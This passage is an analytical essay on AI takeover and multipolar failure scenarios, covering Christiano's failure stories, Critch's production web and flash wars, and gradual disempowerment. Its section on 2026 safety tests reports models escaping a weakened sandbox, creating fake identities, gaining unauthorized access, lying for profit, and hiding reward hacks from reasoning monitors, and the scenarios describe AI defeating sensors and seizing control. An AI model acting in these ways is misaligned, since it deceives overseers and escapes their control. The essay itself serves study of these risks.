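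Shulman seems right about how to describe the outcome, and his correction also shows where rivalry between states matters most. A government could automate its offices and still keep its army under human command. It has much less freedom to keep that command if it expects to fight an army that reacts at machine speed. Military competition can therefore lead states to arm systems that nobody would otherwise have armed. However, Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, could easily imagine a takeover mostly by persuasion, with physical force only an afterthought.

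The exchange also changed how long the slow decline of Part I seems likely to last. Christiano said that the period might be brief in calendar time, with a robot takeover perhaps about a year after things went wrong. Shulman doubted that a half-controlled world would be stable. He expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it to fix the remaining problems, and people who had lost the ability to fix things to soon lose nearly everything. He could imagine one exception, in which AI systems took over the United States and China while Japan kept control of its own AI and robot army. If so, a country could keep control of its machines even if its rivals lost control of theirs.

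### Evidence from safety tests in 2026

Developers now measure some of the behaviour that Christiano worried about, although the measurements are hard to interpret. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on Anthropic's tests of its new model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate an AI system. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5 and 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5, another recent model. Suspicion of being tested also appeared in its output more often than in that of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

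The fall from 39 percent could mean that Mythos 5.2 respects limits better, or that it is better at noticing when someone is checking. For suspicion to explain the whole change, Mythos 5.2 would have to behave perfectly in about 92 percent of the scenarios because it recognized a test, and be as bad as Mythos 5 in the rest. Opus 5.5 counts against that explanation because it did almost as well while voicing suspicion less often. But a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, so this is only modest evidence.

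Sandbox scores seem to be somewhat related to conduct outside the sandbox. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Mythos 5, the model with the poor score, created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a public software-sharing website, during an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic itself called the behaviour severe.

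A model that believes it is being tested is not necessarily more careful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had instructions saying they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Because the exercises called for hacking, they provide little evidence of how a model behaves when it suspects a test of its honesty. But they do show that a model's belief that it is being tested can partly explain bad behaviour as well as good.

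According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and built an automated monitor for that training, modifying the monitor to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it. If a developer instead penalized everything a monitor caught, training could favour policies that did the same things where the monitor would miss them. Even a developer that never trains on a test can select for the appearance of good behaviour by revising a model until the test result looks good.

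None of these figures measures influence-seeking directly. A model that breaks a rule by borrowing a password to finish its assignment may not be seeking power. In its report on the previous version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said that its monitoring found bad actions in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses, and that these were aimed at completing the user's task and not at any independent goal. The company found no long-term strategic deception. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of misalignment from the newer model was still low, but thought that such ratings ultimately rest on "vibes".

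A clean record cannot rule out a competent influence-seeker, because such a system would also behave well while it was still gaining trust. The record is still some reassurance, because Christiano expects occasional open failures along the way, and early influence-seekers should sometimes misjudge their chances and act too soon. The longer developers search without finding a model that acts this way for its own purposes, the less likely it is that training routinely produces such models at present levels of ability.

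## Deploying systems that nobody understands

In Christiano's second story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, people lose control of AI systems that keep pursuing the goal they learned in training, which is to produce results that people will judge good. The systems are not waiting for a chance to revolt. Rivalry makes people deploy these systems faster than anyone can learn to check them. Readers can therefore ask how much of the harm comes from the rivalry and how much from the goal.

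### From judging designs to judging results

The story opens with a boom in which machine learning runs factories, warehouses and building sites, designs the robots that work in them, and invests money based on audits written by other AI systems. Competition first affects investors, who don't know whether the boom is a bubble but can see huge solar farms going up and are afraid of missing out. It also affects states. The US defence establishment has no idea what a war would now look like, and its top priority is for the American boom to keep pace with China's, because falling even a few years behind could make the US irrelevant.

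At this stage people still understand the economy they are building, and engineers can train an AI to design factories by reading its designs and scoring them. Soon they can't follow what the robots do or why one design is better than another, and investors can't assess arguments about where the economy will be in six months. So people judge by results, such as whether customers like a factory's products, whether an investment adviser makes the account grow, and whether a defence system keeps American cities safe in war games.

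Some systems then find ways to produce results that only look good. Christiano imagines an adviser that puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory that colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter despite having no revenue. In one war game, American drones let the enemy take a city because reassuring messages are still coming out of it.

People fix these failures by training on later and better information. If a fund turns out to be a fraud, they heavily penalize the adviser that chose it. They replace the original audits with corrected ones and use satellites to check the city's reports. The systems learn to make sure that nothing looks suspicious the following year either.

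An example with invented numbers shows the limits of this repair. Suppose an adviser scores 6 for an honest investment and 10 for a fraudulent one, with 20 points deducted if anyone discovers the fraud. Fraud has the higher expected score only if the chance of discovery is below 20 percent. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers that threshold to 4 percent. But an adviser that can make discovery impossible scores 10 for fraud however large the penalty is. If the sensors are good enough and the penalties heavy enough, the adviser can gain the extra 4 points only by defeating the sensors.

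### Oversight that nobody can check

People in the story keep adding sensors. They audit the auditors, watch the auditors' offices in case someone threatens them, and install a hundred extra cameras in case someone corrupts the link to one of them. Meanwhile, the economy becomes harder to understand. Automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories. Human chief executives mainly decide what to delegate, and they sound well informed only because AI assistants supply their talking points.

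Many people in Christiano's scenario find this frightening. He compares it to riding a train that is already moving too fast to jump off and speeds up noticeably every month. People still understand enough to scrap the new factories, or to leave them idle while experts work out what is going on. But a country that did this alone would have to accept "military irrelevance", and its own AI systems can produce good forecasts of what would happen if China carried on. Competitive pressure does the most damage at this stage because it is the last one at which people clearly know how to stop. They also have ordinary reasons to continue, since they are getting beautiful new homes and useful products, and nobody can show them what the harm is.

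This society does coordinate. At one point drones can steal, kidnap and extort without anyone tracing them to an owner, and every city needs automated defences. Governments respond with rules and surveillance that make attacks traceable, so that someone is always held responsible for the damage. States also sign treaties against some of the worst offences. People can tell that nobody is dying, although they don't understand how the rules or treaties work.

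Competition also affects which safety rules people adopt. People can tell whether a proposal would reduce American competitiveness, and they strongly prefer to get what they want without that sacrifice. This is sensible if the cheaper rule protects them equally well, but they can measure a rule's cost much better than its protection. Suppose two rules both reduce reported attacks to zero, but one is free and the other costs 5 percent of output because it requires human engineers who understand every inspection. Judging by the reports, people have no reason to pay the 5 percent, even if only the expensive rule would still work after someone had tampered with the sensors.

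The AI watchdogs fail next. For a time they explain dangers clearly enough for people to act, but eventually nobody can tell a real warning from a false one. Ordinary auditors report no problem, while those trained to be more sceptical always report one but can't demonstrate it in terms people would understand. When investigators take a factory apart, they find machinery whose purpose they can't determine.

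By now the systems prevent any catastrophe that a camera would record, including open attempts by other machines to seize power, but they have no reason to prevent one that would never appear in a report. In the end, machines put security flaws into the sensors, destroy some sensors too quickly for anyone to notice, seize data centres and permanently replace the training data with good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Christiano said in the comments that the takeover of the sensors would most likely either kill people incidentally or leave them alive but powerless, with AI systems setting aside a negligible share of their resources for humans.

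One reader thought Christiano's story closely resembled the run-up to the financial crisis of 2007–08, with AI in place of complex financial products. The early stages do look similar, since investors made money from products that even specialists did not fully understand. But in the financial crisis, borrowers stopped paying and banks lost money, so the trouble eventually showed up in the accounts, whereas in Christiano's story the accounts stay perfect.

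Another reader asked why an AI inspector would not expose the plot, given the reward it could earn. The systems are not all on one side, and Christiano said they would compete constantly in ordinary ways, as the marketing systems of McDonald's and Burger King would. But he thought that if an inspector could explain the plot, people would already have trained AI to explain such things to them. So the plot must not look clearly bad even after someone has pointed out every catch. It might rely on machines whose behaviour people could predict only through impossibly expensive experiments. He called this one of the big ways the story is more pessimistic than his usual view. If even a few inspectors could make people understand the plot, the story's ending would be much harder to reach.

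### Taking away the rivalry

If the United States had no rival, it could close its factories for as long as its experts needed. Whether that would solve the problem depends partly on when it closed them. At the runaway-train stage, people could still learn to understand the systems, but once the watchdogs had become useless, they might not even be able to confirm that the machines had stopped.

Rivalry also affects how fast systems are adopted before anyone tries to stop. Christiano listed competition between the United States and China among the things that could lead to very fast adoption. He thought the story would be "significantly less scary" if progress were much slower.

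Even a moderate slowdown could help a great deal. Suppose people can at first check systems up to 100 times as complicated as the ones they have, and that this limit doubles every three years. If the systems' complexity doubles every six months, it passes the limit after about four years. If it doubles every two years, it takes about 40. Growth that is four times slower gives people ten times as long, because their ability to check systems keeps improving in the meantime. If complexity doubled only every three years, it would never pass the limit.

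People would still have to use the time well. In the story, a huge amount of alignment work, done with help from powerful AI, fails. Christiano thinks there is a reasonable chance that the problem is that hard. Even without a foreign rival, investors would fear missing out and most people would enjoy their new houses. A world government that judged AI by the same reports could reach the same ending a few decades later.

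Christiano did not think rivalry made a halt impossible. One reader suggested using AI negotiators to arrange an international agreement to stop until people understood the technology better, and AI-designed surveillance to enforce it. Christiano replied that this was not infeasible and might be the easiest way to avoid the disaster. If governments waited too long, however, they would be enforcing the agreement with sensors they could not check.

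### Taking away the misalignment

Critch asked Christiano which events in the story were failures of outer alignment, and whether the individual machines were misaligned or only the whole ecosystem. Christiano answered that every machine was misaligned. Each one searches for a plan that people will judge to be good in hindsight, and together they create a world that looks good in hindsight. He rejected the idea that some of the machines were trying to help but their interactions got in the way.

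His examples support this. The adviser buys into a Ponzi scheme even though it can predict that its client will be unhappy when the truth comes out. The machines that build the sensor networks deliberately leave flaws that attackers can use, as long as the attackers help keep up the appearance of calm. An aligned watchdog would explain to people how the sensors were likely to fail and advise them on how to prevent it.

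If every machine wanted what its operator wanted, the ending could not happen as Christiano wrote it, but the rivalry would still be dangerous. Two armies of obedient machines could fight a war too fast for any human to follow, and criminals could send out obedient drones. Deaths in such a war would have a different cause from those in Christiano's story, which contains no major war. He explained that absence mostly by the recent lack of major wars. Aligned advisers would also give both governments honest forecasts, which might encourage an agreement or confirm that whichever country stopped first would lose.

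Critch suspected that confusion about outer alignment was leading people to expect too much from technical solutions to alignment. Christiano replied that he didn't expect intent alignment to remove every existential risk from AI, although he thought it would be enough to prevent Critch's production web.

Rohin Shah, who drafted a summary of the story for his Alignment Newsletter, thought it combined a failure of alignment with a failure of coordination, and that it would no longer seem very plausible if people eliminated or greatly reduced either one. Fixing alignment is the more reliable remedy, however, because aligned machines would have no reason to seize the sensors. Ending the rivalry would give people time and the freedom to stop, but they might not use them.

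Rivalry helps explain why people tolerate misaligned machines. Christiano told Critch that nobody had replaced them with aligned ones because no known alternative was "similarly useful". A country without rivals could have settled for something less useful.

### When training hides the problem

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google reported a small real case in which the signs of a problem faded while the problem grew. A training run accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task as the developers intended.

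*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that Google did not use for any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

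If the features in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, combining these figures gives 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would rise from about 11 to about 46, while openly discussed ones would fall only from about 89 to about 80. Someone who counted only the suspicious words would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable run where the penalty could not act on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the silence. It may not have caused the extra hacking, since a model can learn more shortcuts by training for longer.

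The run is good evidence for one step in Christiano's story, that training against the signs of a problem can remove the signs and leave the problem. It is much weaker evidence for the story's ending, in which people lose every independent way to discover such problems. Google found what the reasoning no longer showed by examining the solutions themselves. Rivalry didn't cause Google's mistake either, and the company cites the result as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

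Current models have also produced something like the story's early frauds. In *IA caloteira*, written for the Brazilian technology site Canaltech, Magalhães (2026) reported that Gemini 4 had refused refunds and lied to make a profit. According to Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, a report found that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is encouraging, but open fraud also disappears in Christiano's story once people have trained against it. To tell honesty from concealment, developers need to compare what a model did with what it reported, as Google did.

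### A less competent society

Christiano guessed that the story was at the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations on each of alignment, society and the outcome. If the three were independent, the chance of a world at least that far from his expectations on all of them would be 0.1 to 0.8 percent, but harder alignment makes a bad outcome more likely. A disaster also doesn't need all three to be so extreme. The guesses mainly show that he did not think this was the most likely way for things to go wrong. He also found the story's three-year pace a bit fast, and said the outcome was worse than he expected mainly because he thought people would have longer to work on the problem.

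He thought a real society would probably be a mess much earlier than in his story, with people yelling at each other and AI systems committing widespread fraud and theft until the means of correcting them broke down. He also described versions in which the systems learn a different goal. A system might learn to pursue only its training score, and it would then need to seize only the computers that record that score. Such failures would usually come sooner than the one in his story, and extra sensors would do less to prevent them.

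A forum post of March 2026, *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, argues that researchers have neglected messier disasters involving artificial superintelligence (ASI). It says that most takeover stories need a brilliant AI because they assume a fairly competent society. In a less competent one, an AI only slightly better than people might be able to take over, even if its goals were recognizably bad and some people openly helped it.

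The post's evidence includes incidents at OpenAI and Meta. At OpenAI, a programming error reversed a model's reward, so the model learned to write the most sexually explicit text it could. The team was asleep and noticed only after training had finished. At Meta, an AI agent began deleting the emails of a director of alignment, who had to run to her computer to stop it.

In the post's scenario, laboratories leave out alignment techniques because they raise costs by 2 percent, and officials order a company to switch off safety filters that hurt industrial competitiveness. This society rejects safety measures that would reduce its competitiveness only slightly, while Christiano's prefers measures that don't reduce it at all. Fear of falling behind would be a poor excuse, because even if a safeguard cut a country's growth from 30 percent a year to 28, after ten years the country would still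 have about 86 percent of its former size relative to rivals growing at 30 percent. A company that sells much the same product as its rivals might lose more, but a regulator could require all of them to adopt the safeguard. Where officials exaggerate competitive pressure like this, one government could do better by judging it more carefully, without waiting for its rivals to agree.

The incidents are weak evidence for the larger prediction. The post selected them for being foolish, and in both cases people noticed the problem and could fix it. They show that capable organisations make silly mistakes with AI, but they don't show that governments would ignore deaths.

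One commenter also pointed out that incompetence could make extinction less likely. AI research depends on many things working, and an internet full of scams, malware and faulty code might stop chip production before anyone built a system able to kill everyone. Another commenter hoped that a near miss with severe damage would make organisations more careful. Christiano's story gives a reason to doubt this would be enough, because people in it respond to every early fraud, but their fixes work only against the kinds of failure they can detect.

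## How competition among firms keeps itself going

Replacing a reckless company or government helps only if its successor behaves better. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch argues that a competitive economy can keep producing the same behaviour whoever is in charge. In Christiano's second story, competition mainly hurries people into using machines they can't check. In Critch's stories, it also determines which companies survive and whom they trade with.

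### Processes that outlast the people in them

Critch calls a process a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, if it reaches much the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the rest carry on and the straggler hurries to catch up. The walkers also change places along the way, and whoever is in front chooses the route while the others follow. The process is agent-agnostic because the roles of leader and follower don't depend on who fills them.

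A process can have either property without the other. A group with one guide can still arrive if it loses any other member, but not if it loses the guide. A relay team can run its legs in any order, but it cannot finish if one runner is injured. Critch is interested in processes with both properties, which nobody can stop by removing one participant.

He wondered whether "resilient" would be a better word than "robust". One reader preferred it because people expect a robust thing to be hard to change, whereas a resilient one changes and then recovers. If the economy is resilient in this sense, a reformer may find it easy to slow one company down without having a lasting effect on the economy.

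Critch adds that it is sometimes easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person to leave the group. But the walkers have agreed on a destination and can discuss it on the way, while companies can reach an outcome that none of them chose. The restaurant example therefore illustrates the two properties better than it explains what keeps a market going.

### The production web

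In 1a, the first version of Critch's main story, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and rival technology companies use it to build management assistants. The assistants study a company's cash flow, messages and working relationships and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can run their staff directly and even settle conflicts. Companies that don't use it begin to fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces chief executives.

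The most automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities then trade more and more with one another, and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form the production web, which can supply everything its members need. One of the companies develops an assistant for engineers, which can also improve the management software. Within a few years most of the companies have retired their human workers on very generous terms. They also replace banks, which are too slow for them, with digital currencies that leave auditors almost nothing to examine.

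Antitrust policy judges companies by their effect on consumers, and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods, so harm is nearly impossible to prove in court. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everybody is certain that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone. They gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

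Version 1b reverses the order of automation, with engineering before management. Companies adopt a coding assistant, and one of them later develops the software that replaces managers. The rest of the story stays the same.

In version 1c, some banks automate themselves to keep up, and regulators demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how it will benefit society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow them or lose significance, so governments are under the same kind of pressure as the companies they regulate. People ask their governments to shut the web down, but that would require a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

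In Version 1d, people lose the ability to intervene in less than two years. A fictional company, CoinMart, launches a digital currency and gives away bargaining software to encourage its use. Developers turn the software into decentralized autonomous organizations, programs that arrange deals and collect a share of the profit without a human manager. Five exist by day 30, and by day 150 such organizations have agreements with almost every major company. Some run anonymous news sites that leak true information at useful moments. One pays for free houses, 100,000 a day by the end of the first year, so most people are delighted. Early in the second year, three of the organizations start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five others a day. If none ran out of materials, one factory would become about 60 million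 in ten days.

In all four versions, automation spreads because it is profitable, automated companies do business with one another, and human institutions fall behind. Critch suggests that readers who can easily imagine these stories probably find the market forces behind them realistic.

Critch's stories are persuasive, but that isn't evidence that they are right, because he wrote all four endings. Changing the order in which jobs disappear shows what he means by robustness, but it can't show that a real economy has it. A harder test would change the steps at which people might stop the process. Version 1c partly does this by making regulators more active, but Critch also adds countries that undercut them.

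### Why stopping one company would not be enough

The stories share a sequence that strengthens itself:

1. A company automates its decisions and becomes faster.
2. Slower companies lose business, so they either automate or fail.
3. The survivors prefer to deal with other fast companies.
4. Human checks become the slowest step that remains, so companies remove those too.

The pressure to remove human checks grows as software speeds up the rest of the work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a deal takes ten days of analysis and negotiation, plus one day for a person to approve it. Dropping the approval saves about 9 percent of the time. Once software does the other work in a tenth of a day, the deal takes 1.1 days, and the approval, which still takes a day, accounts for about 91 percent of that. Dropping it now lets the company finish the deal 11 times as fast.

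The time a company saves by giving up human approval also depends on its trading partners. Suppose that a deal needs the extra day if either company insists on approval. If 10 percent of a company's partners have given up their checks, the company can cut its average deal time from 1.1 days to 1.0 by giving up its own. If 90 percent have, it can cut the average to 0.2 days. In this example, the disadvantage of keeping human approval is smallest early on, when people also have the least reason to think they need it, and becomes large as more companies give it up.

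Critch calls competition a control loop because it corrects departures from its course, somewhat like a thermostat reheating a room after someone opens a window. When a company slows down so that people can check its work, its customers move to a faster company, and total production hardly changes. But nobody has chosen a target speed for the economy, as someone chooses a room's temperature, and going faster never stops being profitable.

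Critch warns against treating this loop as an agent with wishes. He values the idea because it lets an analyst predict the result without predicting the details. For example, the analyst could expect software to replace both managers and engineers without knowing which it would replace first.

The same would happen if a boycott closed the largest company in the web. Its rivals would take over its orders and have no more reason than before to keep people involved. A court closing the company under a rule that applied to all of them would have a different effect, because the others would expect the same treatment.

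### Milder competition or better agents

Critch proposes two remedies, which he considers complementary and arguably both necessary. One is to ensure that all the agents involved have strong enough preferences against pushing people aside or letting them die out. The other is to reduce the pressure to produce to a tolerable level and introduce demonstrably more cooperative arrangements between companies. Designing such arrangements is the subject of mechanism design, a branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a good result.

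The first remedy is demanding because it must cover all companies. If protecting people is expensive, a few companies whose systems ignore human survival could take business from the many whose systems value it. The second remedy reduces that advantage, but Critch says more work is needed to establish how much competitive pressure is tolerable in a given industry. Researchers would also have to find out what evidence would convince companies that a new arrangement was more cooperative.

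Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch develop the concept and commented under the name tkgilbert, suggested examining the structure of the market before particular companies, for example by asking whether there are monopolies or unions and whether companies have captured their regulators. He thought the most likely route to multipolar failure was a market failure that might require new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms. The grounds would have to be new because the companies' low prices in the story protect them under the existing standard. Breaking up a company, the usual antitrust remedy, could also backfire. If a court split one large automated company into five rivals, each would have more competitors and more reason to cut its human checks.

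Not every self-sustaining process is harmful, and Critch doesn't object to competition itself. He endorses Clark and Hadfield's proposal for a market in regulation, in which competition to regulate AI would help the rules keep pace with the technology. He also recommends learning from high-reliability organizations, whose routines keep dangerous work safe regardless of who is on duty.

### Flash wars

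In Critch's "flash war", deterrence plays the role that production plays in the production web. Countries A and B each develop AI to monitor the other's weapons and deter an attack. In one version, each system retaliates automatically with enough force to annihilate the enemy and its allies. In another, human officers read the system's output and are under public orders to retaliate if it reports an attack. In both versions, A's system malfunctions and everyone dies. The officers don't prevent this, because they have only the system's report and have promised to act on it.

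Unlike in Bostrom's example, neither government would gain anything by striking first. Each keeps its threat because it fears being without one, and a country that withdrew its threat would soon have reason to restore it.

Critch accepts that one could call a flash war an accident, and that more reliable detectors would make it less likely. He adds that distrust and the lack of any way to calm a crisis are also causes, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe might call structural. But only two countries are involved, so if false alarms are equally likely on both sides, either country could nearly halve the danger by perfecting its own system. The flash war therefore depends more on particular agents than the production web does.

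A war could also be slow, with each side reluctantly building more autonomous robots to kill the other's citizens until nobody was left. Critch thinks a slow war would give peacemakers more chances to intervene.

In the comments, Carl Shulman said it was really hard to make Critch's scenarios happen without an extreme failure to align AI systems with the people they serve. Another commenter replied by describing a flash war in which the AI advisers mean well. Leaders hand over military decisions because they wrongly believe the advisers are extremely competent at them. The advisers recommend hair-trigger commitments to retaliate, explain them openly, and convince the leaders in good faith that they won't lead to catastrophe. Then something triggers the commitments, and the fighting moves too fast for the leaders to stop it.

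Shulman found it implausible that governments would delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. If AI was powerful enough for a state to let it launch nuclear weapons, he expected it to be at least decent at forecasting the risk and to warn its owners. The commenter replied that leaders might see a system outperform people in many fields and assume it was just as good in this one. Rivalry could make them impatient to deploy it before anyone had checked. Even if they could take back control once a war began, they might decide against it for fear of being at a disadvantage during the switch.

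Shulman is probably right that a system able to run a war would understand in general that wars can escalate. But leaders would have trouble checking its forecasts. People can compare a weather model's predictions with the weather every day, but nobody has a record of nuclear wars to compare with a military adviser's predictions. So the commenter's story requires only that the advisers' mistakes in this one field be hard to find and that leaders be in too much of a hurry to look for them, not that the advisers be very stupid.

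### Slack in real economies

One reader called Critch's post among the most important ever written on AI catastrophe, but objected that almost all of its scenarios assume an efficient economy, in which a large share of companies always can and do make the most efficient change. Real companies may face a backlash from their customers, and the largest can be inefficient for a long time without failing. The reader expected that Critch could resolve most of these problems by working out the scenarios further.

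The objection is strongest for the industries that Critch puts at the centre of the web. Many local electricity networks have no competitor to lose customers to if they are slow, and a public authority sets their prices. In construction, a day of human approval adds only about half a percent to a project that takes 180 days, so a builder who keeps it is barely slower than one who doesn't. If robots could put up the same building in six hours, as they do with houses in version 1d, that day would make up 80 percent of the project's total time. Companies would therefore feel little pressure to remove people from such decisions until machines had also sped up the physical work.

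Like the cash reserves in Ngo's objection to Christiano, such slack delays the process without necessarily ending it, and a new automated company can enter the industry in the meantime. Customers who prefer to deal with people may protect restaurants and law firms, but a steelworks sells to other companies, which care mainly about price and delivery. But a ten-year delay would give regulators a long time to learn what the companies were doing. Critch's slow stories depend on regulators failing throughout that time. Another commenter thought this required more stupidity and lack of coordination than history has shown so far, though a few episodes came close.

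### When rivalry makes products safer

Critch describes AI companies "racing to the bottom" on safety standards as a RAAP, since any company that keeps its standards falls behind. But he also cites Will Hunt's 2020 study of aviation, which he says emphasized that races to the top and to the middle have happened too, and that competition is likely to work differently in different industries.

Airlines have an obvious reason to compete on safety, or at least to maintain it, because a crash is public and frightens customers away. They also benefit from an industry-wide reporting system. *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (University of North Dakota, 2025) explains that anyone who works in American aviation can report a safety problem anonymously and without punishment. Safety scientists combine the reports with other data to look for warning signs before an accident happens.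 The risk of dying as a passenger on a US airline is now less than 1 in 98 million.

Airlines compete for passengers but share what they learn about danger, which resembles Critch's second remedy. A careful airline therefore helps its rivals to be careful instead of losing ground to them. However, the industry needed more than a century and many hard lessons to develop this practice. People could study each crash and build safer aircraft, but the production web causes no visible harm until people already depend on it. Aviation is therefore better evidence about AI failures that customers can see, such as a medical system that gives dangerous advice, than about a gradual loss of control.

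### Responsibility that belongs to nobody

Critch developed the story further with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in *TASRA* (2023). *TASRA* sorts large-scale harms from AI into six types according to whose actions cause them, whether those people act as one, and whether they intend the harm. The production web belongs to Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility", in which no single institution is mainly responsible for the harmful technology.

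Critch and Russell's real-world example is the flash crash of 2010, when stock-trading programs from many companies interacted so badly that American shares lost more than a trillion dollars within minutes. The crash showed that automated systems with different owners can together do something that none of the owners intended. People reversed the damage afterwards, but Critch and Russell warn that this may not always be possible as AI becomes more powerful and widespread.

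Not all Type 1 harms involve competition. In another Type 1 story, employers use a free program to predict which applicants are likely to be arrested. People who resemble past offenders can't find work, some steal to live, and the police use the same program to decide whom to investigate. The arrests then make its predictions look right. This process also keeps itself going whichever employers take part, but an employer with no rivals might use the program just as readily.

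Critch and Russell's retelling of the production web story separates two pressures that the 2021 post did not distinguish. Companies automate internally to work faster, and they prefer automated trading partners so that their deals go faster. Critch and Russell also say more about where the companies' goals come from. The software has learned to imitate human business leaders, and pursues some mixture of profit, size, market share and social status. The ending is also less certain than in the 2021 post. People may manage to shut the web down, which would cause decades of economic disruption and perhaps famine. Or they may end up at war with the companies, or die before they can organize a defence.

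Critch and Russell cite the regulation of lead in food as a precedent. People can't detect a trace of lead in one meal, but small amounts build up and damage mental health, so governments test food and make shops keep records. Critch and Russell suggest that companies could report their use of computing power as they already report their use of money. They add that rules in only a few places may affect where harmful algorithms run but not whether they run, as happens in version 1c. They ultimately want institutions that can monitor how computer systems interact worldwide. Such monitoring would address the regulators' ignorance in version 1a, but the governments in 1c also have no way to stop the companies without a civil war.

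### Gradual disempowerment

The fullest later version of the argument leaves out the closed circle of companies. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that small improvements in AI could cause people to lose control of the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI systems ever conspired to seize power. David Krueger, who criticized the words "accident" and "misuse", co-wrote the paper.

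They begin by asking why companies and states serve people as well as they do. They think voting and shopping are part of the answer, but that the need for human work matters more. Labour receives about 60 percent of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. Companies therefore need people both to make things and to buy them, and states need people to pay taxes. If AI did most of the work, people would lose this hold over companies and states. Nobody knows how those institutions would then behave, because this has never happened.

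Competition plays the same role here as in Critch's stories. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to be at a serious disadvantage, possibly to the point of failure. But they also give reasons for replacing people that would apply even to a company with no rivals. An employer can copy software at little cost and run it day and night, and payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules apply to human workers but not to AI. Students and employers may also stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take it over, which leaves fewer people able to compete with AI when it does.

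The three institutions can undermine each other's defences. If a state tries to protect workers, for instance, the companies that profit from replacing them can spend some of that profit on changing the law and public opinion. In relative disempowerment, the milder outcome, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, as in Christiano's answer to Hanson. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials until people can't afford to live. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a similar decline and adds that people would lose the skills they needed to regain control.

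*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in real life, argues that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If so, the early winners would still include people who could notice problems, but workers could also lose their jobs to competition long before any company had removed people from its decisions.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the process as an accumulation of local decisions to delegate, many of them rational. Companies have boards and countries have governments, but humanity has no central authority or designed control loop. This sharpens the contrast in Critch's account, in which competition corrects any company that slows down but no comparable mechanism corrects the economy when it moves in a direction people dislike.

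Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of human influence would be effectively irreversible, which is the weakest part of their argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals, the rules or the person in charge. Dependence therefore does not have to end in disempowerment. The loss would be permanent only if people also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. An official might still have the legal power to overrule an AI system but no practical way to use that power. A useful test would be whether officials ever overrule the system and whether it then changes course.

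Another objection, from *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that gradual accounts, including this one, assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. That loss of power could itself interrupt the progress. Households that lost their wages would buy less, and angry voters might block new data centres while their votes still counted. But unless the interruption lasted, or people used it to change the incentives, the same pressures would return when progress resumed.

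The comparison with oil states gives the argument some empirical support, though less than its advocates suggest. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) accepts the account of disempowerment and compares a future AI economy to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments rely mainly on oil revenue. Its claim that most of their citizens live in abject poverty is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich countries whose citizens have little political power. These two countries fit relative disempowerment much better than absolute disempowerment. Norway also earns a lot from oil and has remained a democracy, which suggests that institutions built before the oil revenue arrives can survive it.

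The same paper proposes a tax on AI use, and urges governments to pass it before they lose their reasons to care about citizens. The timing makes sense if the argument is right, but the tax alone would not remove the danger. A government funded by the tax would depend on AI companies for its income, which is the situation Kulveit and colleagues fear. Citizens would also need a legal claim to the money that a later government could not easily revoke.

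## Whether competition can ruin the owners of obedient systems

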